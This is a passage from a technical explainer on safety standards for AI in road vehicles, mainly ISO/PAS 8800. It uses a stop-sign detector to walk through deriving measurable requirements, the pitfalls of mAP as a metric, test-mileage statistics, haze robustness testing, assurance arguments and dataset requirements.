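The class depends on more than the name of the algorithm. ISO/IEC explain that if a known scientific relationship connects a function's inputs to its behaviour, the model is likely to be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets functional safety requirements. Combustion is well understood, so a small engine model with a few measured inputs might qualify for Class I, for which ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient. A large neural network in the same controller would more likely be Class II. No scientific theory connects pixels to speed limits, so the sign detector is Class II if the team can point to methods for data,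 testing and monitoring that ensure the necessary properties, and Class III otherwise.

These classifications help a team see how difficult its argument will be but don't determine what the team must do. TR 5469 contains no requirements and gives only a qualitative comparison of the risk for each combination of class and level. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to the two scales but doesn't incorporate them into its provisions.

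### Does the vehicle drive itself?

For a vehicle at level 3 or 4, the team should add ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025). It gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and what to do after deployment, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Its scope, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, includes trucks and buses but exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when the document was published. A company that began its level 3 project in 2024 therefore does not have to apply it.

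UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, has a narrower scope. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the vehicle or is expected to intervene in the driving, which suits a level 4 robotaxi better than a level 3 car. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes how that edition added self-driving trucks.

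UL 4600 requires a vehicle's developer to build a safety case and have it evaluated. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting with UL, warned that a vehicle that conforms to the standard can still crash. He is quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as saying that "acceptably safe" means that the rate of losses is acceptably low, "but it's not going to be zero".

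A sign detector that sets the speed in a level 2 car therefore needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. In a new level 4 vehicle, the same detector also comes under ISO/TS 5083, and under UL 4600 if the company chooses it. The engine controller needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 in either vehicle, although the safety case for the level 4 vehicle has to account for the controller.

### The structure of ISO/PAS 8800

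ISO/PAS 8800 has 172 pages. After clauses on conformity and on how AI fits into the rest of the vehicle's safety engineering, nine clauses cover the work to be done. Each has objectives, general requirements and a list of work products, which are the documents and other results that an assessor can inspect.

The reference safety lifecycle links these activities. The team derives safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, then chooses a type of model and an architecture. It specifies and checks the datasets, tests the model and the system around it, and analyses what could still go wrong. The lifecycle continues after release with monitoring and, if necessary, retraining. *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介* (陳, 2025), a Taiwanese briefing, sets out the development stages in an order close to the V of ISO 26262, from system design through component design, implementation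 and verification to tests of the whole system. The main difference is that ISO expects the team to go through the stages several times. When tests show that the sign detector fails in snow, the team may return to the data, the architecture or the original requirement.

The assurance argument draws on all these stages. ISO calls for a separate argument for each project, supported by evidence from that project, and provides an example structure in Annex B.

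The document also has a model of causes, which traces unsafe behaviour by the vehicle back to its origin. Random hardware errors and systematic errors are familiar from ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 adds "output insufficiencies", where the AI system gives an inadequate answer although nothing has broken. For the sign detector, the chain might look like this:

1. The training data contain hardly any signs partly covered by snow.
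2. The model has not learned to read such signs.
3. It reads a snow-covered 30 as an 80.
4. The car speeds up in a residential street.

The team can act at any step. It can require more images of snowy signs, test them as a separate group, reject readings that differ widely from the map, or limit how quickly the car may accelerate after a new reading. ISO uses the model this way to derive both safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

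Annex C, the gap analysis of ISO 26262 for ML, is only seven pages long. Another annex deals with identifying software units inside neural networks. Salay and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that each model fits within one unit. All the annexes are informative, so a company can conform without following them.

### The case for and against general requirements

ISO acknowledges in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, because AI has so many applications and the technology changes so quickly. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument. It concentrates on ML but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

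The variety of uses is a good reason for this choice. An engine model with five numerical inputs and a detector that processes millions of pixels need different tests, and a miss rate doesn't apply to the engine model. The pace of change is another reason, since a 2024 table of approved neural network techniques might have become outdated even faster than the programming tables in ISO 26262. Koopman made a similar argument for UL 4600, telling Underwriters Laboratories that safety cases can accommodate a fast-changing technology.

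However, two companies can both conform to ISO/PAS 8800 with very different levels of rigour. One supplier might require its sign detector to miss no more than one sign in a thousand, and test it separately at night, in snow and on faded signs. A competitor might accept 20 misses in a thousand, averaged over mostly clear daytime images. Both can derive requirements, choose a metric and a threshold, run their tests and write an argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an evaluation of the argument. A strict assessor might reject the competitor's argument, but a more lenient one might accept it, and a carmaker buying a detector would then see two claims of conformity to the same document.

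CARIAD's complaint that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how to achieve an ASIL is about the same weakness. Burton (2024), in *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Safety Standards*, calls for industry consensus on best practices, which would give assessors something to compare an argument with.

AI applications vary too much for a single document to set one threshold for all of them, but this is a weaker reason for having no minimum for a particular task. For example, cars from many manufacturers need to read the same speed limit signs, so the manufacturers could agree on conditions that every test must include and still leave the choice of model open. The plans for the next version suggest that ISO's committee now wants to combine general requirements with more specific ones.

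### Revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposal for a second PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), in favour of a series of full International Standards. It registered the first two projects on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detailed requirements for particular methods, such as ML, and examples of applications.

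Registration only puts a project on the committee's work programme, so developers will have to use the 2024 document for some time. ISO must convert or withdraw that document by December 2030, because a PAS can last no more than six years.

The same working group began two Technical Reports in June 2026. The first, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), may show assessors what a reasonable argument looks like. The second, listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), addresses the problem of unequal rigour more directly. But neither can set minimum requirements, because both are Technical Reports.

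The standards that ISO/PAS 8800 extends are changing as well:

- **ISO 26262.** In January 2024 UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027 and named AI among the topics that need updates. Omnex now expects 2028. The parts are moving at different speeds. The ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026, while DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024) lists Part 6, the software part, as a working draft.
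- **ISO 21448.** DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025) gives 14 October 2025 as the start of work on a new edition.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will succeed TR 5469 and have more authority. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 will contain requirements, and a company will be able to claim conformity with it once it is published. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes these requirements as a supplement to existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, an early version for national standards bodies, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, 2026).

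#### The project led by China and the United States

In September 2026 Chinese state media announced an ISO project on AI safety in cars, with joint leaders from China and the United States and experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that existing international standards in this area offer only general principles and lack detailed rules for automated driving. The new standard is supposed to turn those principles into measurable criteria, with requirements for architecture, model design, hardware and datasets.

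Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for an automated driving system. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. If perception, prediction and planning received equal shares, and a failure in any of them counted as a failure of the whole system, each could fail at most once in 30,000 hours.

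This would supply the missing step from a target for the vehicle to one for the model. Whether the target is strict enough depends on what counts as a failure. At one failure in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for an hour a day would have ten failures daily. That might be tolerable if most end with the car stopping safely at the roadside, but not if they are crashes. For comparison, the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal is less than one in 100 million hours.

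王 gives no ISO number for the project, so its relation to the planned ISO 8800 series is unclear. The figure comes from an interview and could change before the committee agrees on a text.

### What a certificate of conformity attests

Companies already advertise certificates for ISO/PAS 8800. Certification bodies that companies hire to assess their work issue these certificates; ISO does not. In August 2026, CHIP Online's *Otomobiller akıllandıkça riskler değişiyor* reported that the Chinese carmaker Chery had received one, along with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. Both certificates relate to how Chery develops and manages the AI systems in its cars.

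A certificate for a development process is evidence that the company has procedures for deriving requirements, handling data, testing models and building assurance arguments. It does not show how often a particular sign detector misreads signs, or whether the assurance argument for that detector is sound, since that depends on evidence from the specific project. It also differs from type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

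Some certificates may cover a single product instead of a process, so a carmaker should first check the certificate's scope. For a sign detector, it would then ask the supplier for the assurance argument, the threshold for misread signs and the reasons for it, and the results from tests at night, in snow and on faded signs.

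## Setting measurable safety requirements and testing the model against them

A supplier that allows its sign detector to miss one sign in a thousand should be able to explain where that number came from. The explanation has to start with the vehicle, because safety depends on how often the car drives past a sign without reacting. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives such a limit for stop signs. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body, to show how a team can apply ISO/PAS 8800.

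The example concerns a self-driving vehicle with a video camera. In each frame, a neural network draws a box around every object it finds and labels the object. Other software collects these detections over many frames and decides whether to brake.

### From missed signs to missed frames

The derivation begins with an analysis under ISO 26262 that sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, but if the limit were one miss and the car passed 200 stop signs in that distance, it would be allowed to miss 0.5% of them.

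The model works on frames, however, and sees each sign many times as the car approaches. Hawkins therefore sets three requirements for it:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

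The distance in the first requirement has to leave the car room to stop comfortably. Engineers work it out from the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road.

Missing 5% of frames may or may not be compatible with missing 0.5% of signs. Suppose the car overlooks a sign only when the model misses it in ten frames running. If the errors in different frames are independent, the probability is

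$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in ten trillion, and the car will practically never miss a sign. But a branch may hide part of the sign, or low sun may shine into the lens throughout the approach. If one such cause spoils every frame, ten frames are no better than one, and the car misses one sign in twenty. Over 200 signs that makes ten misses, ten times the assumed limit. The model meets the 95% requirement in both cases.

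Real errors fall between these extremes, but consecutive frames show almost the same picture, so independence is the less realistic assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row.

Taking a majority vote among frames improves accuracy less when the frames share errors. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required 80% accuracy in every frame, so the car uses the majority result across frames. With five frames and 80% accuracy in each, the majority is right 94% of the time if the errors are independent. If all five frames share the same errors, the majority is right 80%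 of the time, the same as a single frame.

A team can avoid the problem by keeping a per-sign requirement, such as "miss no more than one stop sign in 200", and testing the model on complete approaches to signs. The per-frame miss rate can still serve as a target during development.

The limits on false and missed detections make sense only together with the rule that the software uses to combine frames. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1% produces a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. A car that braked for each of these would risk rear-end collisions, so the decision software has to wait until a sign has been detected in several frames. But the more frames it requires, the more likely it is to miss a real sign.

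### From three requirements to one score

Developers compare object detectors with a few standard measures. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. With $TP$ for correct detections, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A detection counts as correct only if its box is in roughly the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area the predicted box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and many tests accept a score of 0.5 or higher.

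The model also attaches a confidence score to each detection, and developers choose the score above which the car acts on it. Lowering this threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all object classes and, in some tests, also over several IoU thresholds.

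Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single requirement that the mean average precision (mAP) for detecting a stop sign be at least 0.90. A robustness requirement adds that the model must maintain this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

A detector can reach this score and still miss too many signs. In a test on 1,000 frames with one stop sign each, for example, a model might find 920 signs, raise no false alarms, and miss the other 80 at every threshold. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and then drops to zero, so the AP is 0.92. The model passes because its perfect precision compensates for the missed signs, but it misses the sign in 8% of the frames and the safety requirement allows only 5%.

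Average precision (AP) can also hide missed signs because it covers every possible confidence threshold, while the car uses only one. If developers set that threshold high to prevent false alarms, a model with an excellent AP may find only 80% of the signs on the road.

Precision also depends on how common stop signs are in the test. Consider a model that detects 95% of stop signs and falsely reports one in 1% of the frames that have none. In a test of 10,000 frames, half of which contain a stop sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.99. In 10,000 frames from a road where only one frame in a hundred contains a stop sign, the same model makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, and precision falls to 0.49.

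Position is the hardest requirement to translate, because IoU compares pixels and the safety requirement is in metres. Suppose a sign 75 metres away fills a box 15 pixels wide and high, and the model draws a box 14 pixels wide and high inside it. The IoU is 0.87, which most tests would accept. But if the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign about 80 metres away. That is an error of about 5 metres, and the limit is 1.2 metres.

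Hawkins says that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold by calculating distances from the images. The calculation is meant to show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. As worded, this check would show only that the threshold is not needlessly strict. To show that it is strict enough, the team has to prove the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the detection fail.

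In their earlier guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related problem with records from vehicles on the road. If a log shows only that a classifier failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed something, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to interpret the data conservatively.

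mAP is convenient for comparing dozens of candidate models, but the safety case needs separate results for misses, false alarms and position errors, measured at the threshold the car will use.

### How much testing a target needs

Even a well-chosen limit is of little use if nobody can test whether the model meets it. The simplest calculation concerns a test without any failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

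$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that the car misses no more than 0.5% of stop signs, the team needs 600 approaches without a miss. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that takes 3,000 miles of driving. Each approach to a sign counts as one trial. Sixty frames from each of ten signs also make 600 images, but they count as only ten trials if the errors within an approach share a cause.

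The rule also applies to time. 王 reported a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours for a planned ISO standard. Showing that a system meets this limit would require 30,000 failure-free hours, for example 100 cars driving for 300 hours each. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Rare events require an impractical amount of test driving. The research organisation RAND put the rate of reported injuries on American roads at 77 per 100 million miles. An autonomous vehicle would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches this rate. For deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, RAND put the distance at 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

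#### What the rule assumes

The calculation holds only under certain conditions:

- The trials are independent. If failures come in clusters, 30,000 hours contain less information than the formula supposes.
- The test conditions match later use. Hours on dry motorways do not count towards a claim about snow.
- The software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so retraining the model sets the count back to zero unless the team can argue that earlier results still apply.
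- Somebody notices every failure. A missed sign on an empty road leaves no trace unless the team compares the recording with the true positions of the signs.

The first assumption is particularly doubtful for driving. Salako and Muhammad describe it as approximate "at best" for a classifier that makes successive decisions. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can seriously undermine a cautious claim, though it is sometimes harmless. They also found scenarios in which a test without failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while an unbroken run of successes does not show whether failures cluster.

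*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without failures. Readers also often mistake the 95% for the probability that the system meets the target. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a belief about the failure rate before the test. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that starting belief.

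The choice of statistical method can change the published failure rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW prepared its first level 3 system for release, has an example with 2,000 hours of lane-keeping data and no failures. The framework uses the average of the Bayesian distribution, which gives an estimate of one failure per 2,000 hours. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 667 hours from the same data. Both calculations are valid, so a carmaker comparing two suppliers has to know which one each used.

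#### Ways to need less testing

BMW's approach is to estimate how often each component fails and use those estimates to calculate the failure probability of the whole system. In another of its examples, a camera, a lidar and a radar each encounter 1,000 pedestrians. The camera misses none, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. The car brakes when at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the combination fails is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a black box would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

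The hundredfold reduction also depends on independence. Errors are more likely to be independent between sensors that work on different physical principles than between consecutive frames from one camera. But rain can impair several sensors at once, so the car detects an obstacle later, and it also makes the road slippery, so the car needs more distance to stop. The BMW framework therefore includes identifying such common influences and modeling them explicitly.

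Assessors can also count evidence from before the test, such as the quality of the design. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. The prior confidence then needs its own justification.

The rule of three is still a useful check on ambitious claims. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that calculating what the evidence would support under ideal conditions exposes overoptimism. For example, 5,000 hours of driving without a failure does not establish a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours, even if every assumption holds.

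### Testing the stop-sign detector

In the BSI example, people who took no part in developing the model create the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who can see the test images tend to make the model handle those particular images and neglect the general problem. The guidance therefore calls for keeping the verification data from the developers, and BMW's framework likewise recommends restricting their access.

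The testers add images from the extremes of each range in the robustness requirement. They also ask experts which combinations of conditions, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light, are hard for human drivers or have troubled earlier autonomous systems. If they cannot get real photographs of a combination, they alter existing photographs.

Testers have to select which combinations of conditions to test. The requirement lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below 5% in one combination takes 60 signs without a miss. Showing this for every combination would take more than 100,000 signs, though some combinations may never occur.

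A test set with many added hard cases, such as signs that are damaged or in fog, no longer represents ordinary driving, so its overall miss rate does not estimate the rate on the road. The team should report the hard cases separately and use a representative sample for the claim about misses per 1,000 miles.

#### How much haze the model can take

Fog is especially difficult for the camera in the example, so Hawkins examines it with DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for testing image classifiers against effects such as haze and blur. It mixes each pixel $x$ of an image with a uniform haze colour $C$:

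$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

At a haze level $\varepsilon$ of 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 it is a solid block of colour. The tool searches for the level at which the model starts to get an image wrong. It tries the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from right to wrong, and repeats this until the interval is very small.

Hawkins reports that the chosen model, 3b, keeps its mAP at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5, where every pixel is half image and half haze. This pass mark is clear but difficult to relate to weather, because real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If fog blocks half the light from a sign at 20 metres, only a sixteenth gets through from 80 metres, a haze level of about 0.94. A detector that works only up to 0.5 would detect the sign in such fog from about 20 metres, too late for a comfortable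 stop at 50 km/h.

The test is also supposed to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The example contains no measurements of human drivers, so it does not establish that.

The published DeepCert experiments concern a simpler task than the BSI example. Paterson and colleagues measured how often models named the right limit in 32-by-32-pixel images of German speed limit signs. The models did not have to find the sign in a street scene, and they were scored on plain accuracy instead of mAP. The results still show why such tests are worth doing, because the model that scores best on clear images can be the weaker one in thick haze. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear images, with 98.8% against 98.4% for model 3B, but 3B did better above a haze level of about 0.7.

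Accuracy on one speed limit class seemed almost unaffected by haze because both models assigned a completely hazed image to that class. They therefore classified these signs correctly even when the signs were no longer visible.

DeepCert can also prove that a network will label an image correctly at every haze level up to a limit, whereas a test covers only the levels tried. The published proofs cover 30 images for each of two small networks, which labeled 82% and 85% of clear images correctly. The results for Model 3B come only from tests. For one image, the two small networks tolerated equally small arbitrary changes to the pixels, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other, so a guarantee about tiny pixel changes is little help in predicting how much fog a network can withstand.

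### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of targets and simulation

Under the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists, every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, but the requirements do not set the pass marks. The test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. The team must trace each refined requirement to its origin and justify it as reasonable. It must also seek confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, which a score for intended behaviour cannot provide.

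If the model meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team has to report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. For the stop-sign detector, the team would tell them that the evidence covers haze levels only up to 0.5. The engineers could then add a sensor or exclude thicker fog from the ODD.

One part of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments, and another covers metrics and threshold design. An informative annex describes typical performance metrics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies discovered during operation to derive requirements, so the thresholds may change after release.

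ISO/PAS 8800 also compares virtual with physical testing, adapting the general framework in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The closest requirement in Hawkins's list is that the team must identify differences between the development environment and the car's own computer and assess their effect on safety. Meeting it would not show that a simulated street resembles a real one. Hawkins and colleagues, however, require evidence that a simulator represents the actual operating environment, and warn that simulators often handle sensor noise badly, for example reflections in lidar data.

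ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2026), addresses this gap for automated driving by setting out a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. ISO's record gives its publication date as 7 October 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international standard of its kind and examines how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

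The last of these matters because a simulator can be good enough for one purpose but not another. A simulator that reproduces braking distances accurately may show fog as a uniform grey layer, which would make it suitable for testing the brakes but not the stop-sign detector. ISO's draft scope covered open-loop tests, in which the model's output does not affect its next input, and closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car reacts to the output and the scene changes accordingly.

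Manufacturers can use the scheme to support their evidence for type approval under the new UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. As a PAS, it is not yet a full International Standard.

### The assurance argument, claim by claim

A team needs an assurance argument to connect its test results to the claim that a model is safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 treats this argument as work that continues throughout the system's life. A team that writes the safety claim before testing can see which evidence it will need.

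AMLAS, a method developed by Hawkins and colleagues at York, divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, which breaks a claim into narrower claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with separate symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, reports 34 items of evidence from the full process.

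For the stop-sign detector, the main claims would look like this:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence in the example | A doubt to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment | The three requirements, the ODD and the vehicle's design | Is the permitted number of missed signs low enough? |
| Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of them | A justification for the mAP of 0.90 | Can the model pass and still miss 8% of frames? |
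| Data | The data are good enough to produce such a model | Data requirements and checks against them | Do the data cover the conditions in the ODD? |
| Learning | The team chose and trained the model appropriately | Development log and internal test results | Did the team choose a model whose score hides misses? |
| Verification | Independent checks show that the model meets each requirement | Verification results, including the haze test | Does artificial haze resemble fog? |
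| Deployment | The requirements still hold in the car and during operation | Outside the example | Do errors in consecutive frames share a cause? |

The top claim depends on the vehicle's engineers having set the right requirements for the component. AMLAS assumes they have, and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. If the engineers have allowed too many missed signs, the car can be dangerous even if the argument for the model is flawless.

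At the verification stage, the team must present test results, a mathematical proof or both for each requirement, and show that the verification was independent of development. It must also show that the test platform is representative of the one in the car. AMLAS includes this last claim in its template but does not develop it, so the team must work out for itself what evidence is enough.

In the deployment stage, the team considers whether the car stays safe when the model is wrong. They predict likely errors and record them, then argue that the car will detect them and respond acceptably. One predictable error is losing sight of a sign for two frames while a lorry passes in front of it. The tracking software can handle this by assuming that the sign is still there.

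AMLAS is guidance from a university, and a company can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without following it. It mainly covers supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, replacing fixed datasets with plans for training and testing.

### Do such arguments invite confirmation bias?

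Critics can argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The definition of a safety case that Hawkins and colleagues adopt calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, so the conclusion is fixed before the work begins. A team with a release date will collect evidence that fits that conclusion, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete.

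The stop-sign example shows how easily this can happen. Every branch of the argument has some evidence and the conclusion sounds reasonable, so a reader may not notice the problems. The score can hide missed signs, the fog comparison included no human drivers, and errors in different frames may not be independent.

Defenders reply that engineers would have the same bias without a written argument, and their reasoning would be harder to challenge. AMLAS calls for teams to state their assumptions and uncertainties and to separate verification from development. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an evaluation of the finished argument. A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, goes further by requiring teams to address defeaters explicitly, as Salako and Muhammad note. A defeater is a reason a claim could be false despite the evidence for it, and the questions in the last column of the table are examples. *A Scalable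 Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to self-driving cars.

The reply is convincing only if somebody has the time, access and incentive to find defeaters. Developers who must list objections to their own models may list only those they can already answer. An outside assessor with the raw results could check, for instance, whether frame errors share a cause by counting how often the detector misses the same sign in ten consecutive frames. If that happens on one approach in fifty, the car misses four signs per 1,000 miles under the assumptions used earlier, and the claim fails however high the mAP is.

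## Specifying and checking the training data

If a detector keeps missing one kind of stop sign, its training data may have included too few signs of that kind. The team can check this much more easily if somebody wrote down what the data had to contain. Under Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, build, test and maintain a dataset much as they would software.

### The dataset lifecycle

The clause is about finding and correcting dataset insufficiencies, which are shortcomings, such as missing conditions or wrong labels, that can lead the model to break a safety requirement. ISO divides the work into seven activities. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes them as part of a framework developed at the chipmaker Qualcomm and revised in 2026. The right-hand column gives possible examples for a stop-sign detector.

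| Activity | What the team does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Looks for insufficiencies, their causes and their effects | The collection car stays in the garage on wet days, so few images show rain |
| Requirements | States what the data must contain | Images of every sign in heavy rain |
| Design | Plans the sources, labels and additional information | Drives on wet days, with the rain level recorded for each image |
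| Implementation | Collects, generates and labels the data | Labellers draw a box around each sign |
| Verification | Checks the data against the requirements | Somebody counts the images with heavy rain |
| Validation | Checks that the data suit their purpose | A model trained on them can read signs in real rain |
| Maintenance | Keeps the data up to date after release | The team adds a new design of sign |

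Safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's 16 pages, more than any other activity. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm compare four methods for it, all of which depend on expert judgement. In a hazard and operability study, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data, so "less rain" prompts them to ask whether there are enough images of rain. A fault tree works backwards from a hazard, such as the car driving past a stop sign, to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from a failure, such as a labeller skipping half-hidden signs, to its effect on the car. System-theoretic process analysis covers decisions and feedback in the whole process, such as an order to retrain the model when nobody has checked how the new images change the mix. The team uses the guide words and the process analysis to find problems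 broadly, and the other two methods for detail.

The team can choose its methods, but it must do the analysis. Hawkins lists seven requirements from the clause, all worded with "shall". The team must:

- define a lifecycle for the datasets it uses to develop the AI system;
- plan for repeated changes to the data, in response to new safety requirements and to problems on the road;
- include gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance;
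- identify the properties of the data that matter for safety, and use them in the different phases;
- analyse possible insufficiencies, their root causes and whether they could break a safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures;
- make the dataset requirements traceable to the AI safety requirements.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* says that traceability has to work in both directions. An assessor can then find which images serve the requirement to detect signs in rain, or which safety requirement lies behind a requirement for 10,000 images. If the vehicle's engineers raise the detection distance from 80 to 100 metres, the team can use these links to see that it now needs images of smaller, more distant signs.

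None of the seven requirements specifies a number of images, a measure of variety or a test for completeness. The team has to decide these itself and defend its choices in the assurance argument.

### Five requirements for the stop-sign data

In the BSI example, Hawkins derives the data requirements from the model's performance and robustness requirements, using four criteria. Relevance is how well the data represent the vehicle's equipment and surroundings. Accuracy is how correct the labels and boxes are. Balance is whether the data contain enough examples of each class, including rare ones. Completeness is how fully the data show every class under all the conditions in the robustness requirement.

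The team had about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. It set aside 20% of each class for internal tests.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the team checked or met it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: The images sufficiently represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The collection camera was a different one, but had comparable performance and identical resolution |
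| Relevance | DR2: All signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | The team searched for German signs that do not apply in the UK and removed them |
| Accuracy | DR3: Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The labellers received training, and the team inspected a random sample |
| Balance | DR4: Each sign in the UK regulations of 2016 has an equal number of examples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed limit signs |
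| Completeness | DR5: The data represent each viable combination of conditions | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

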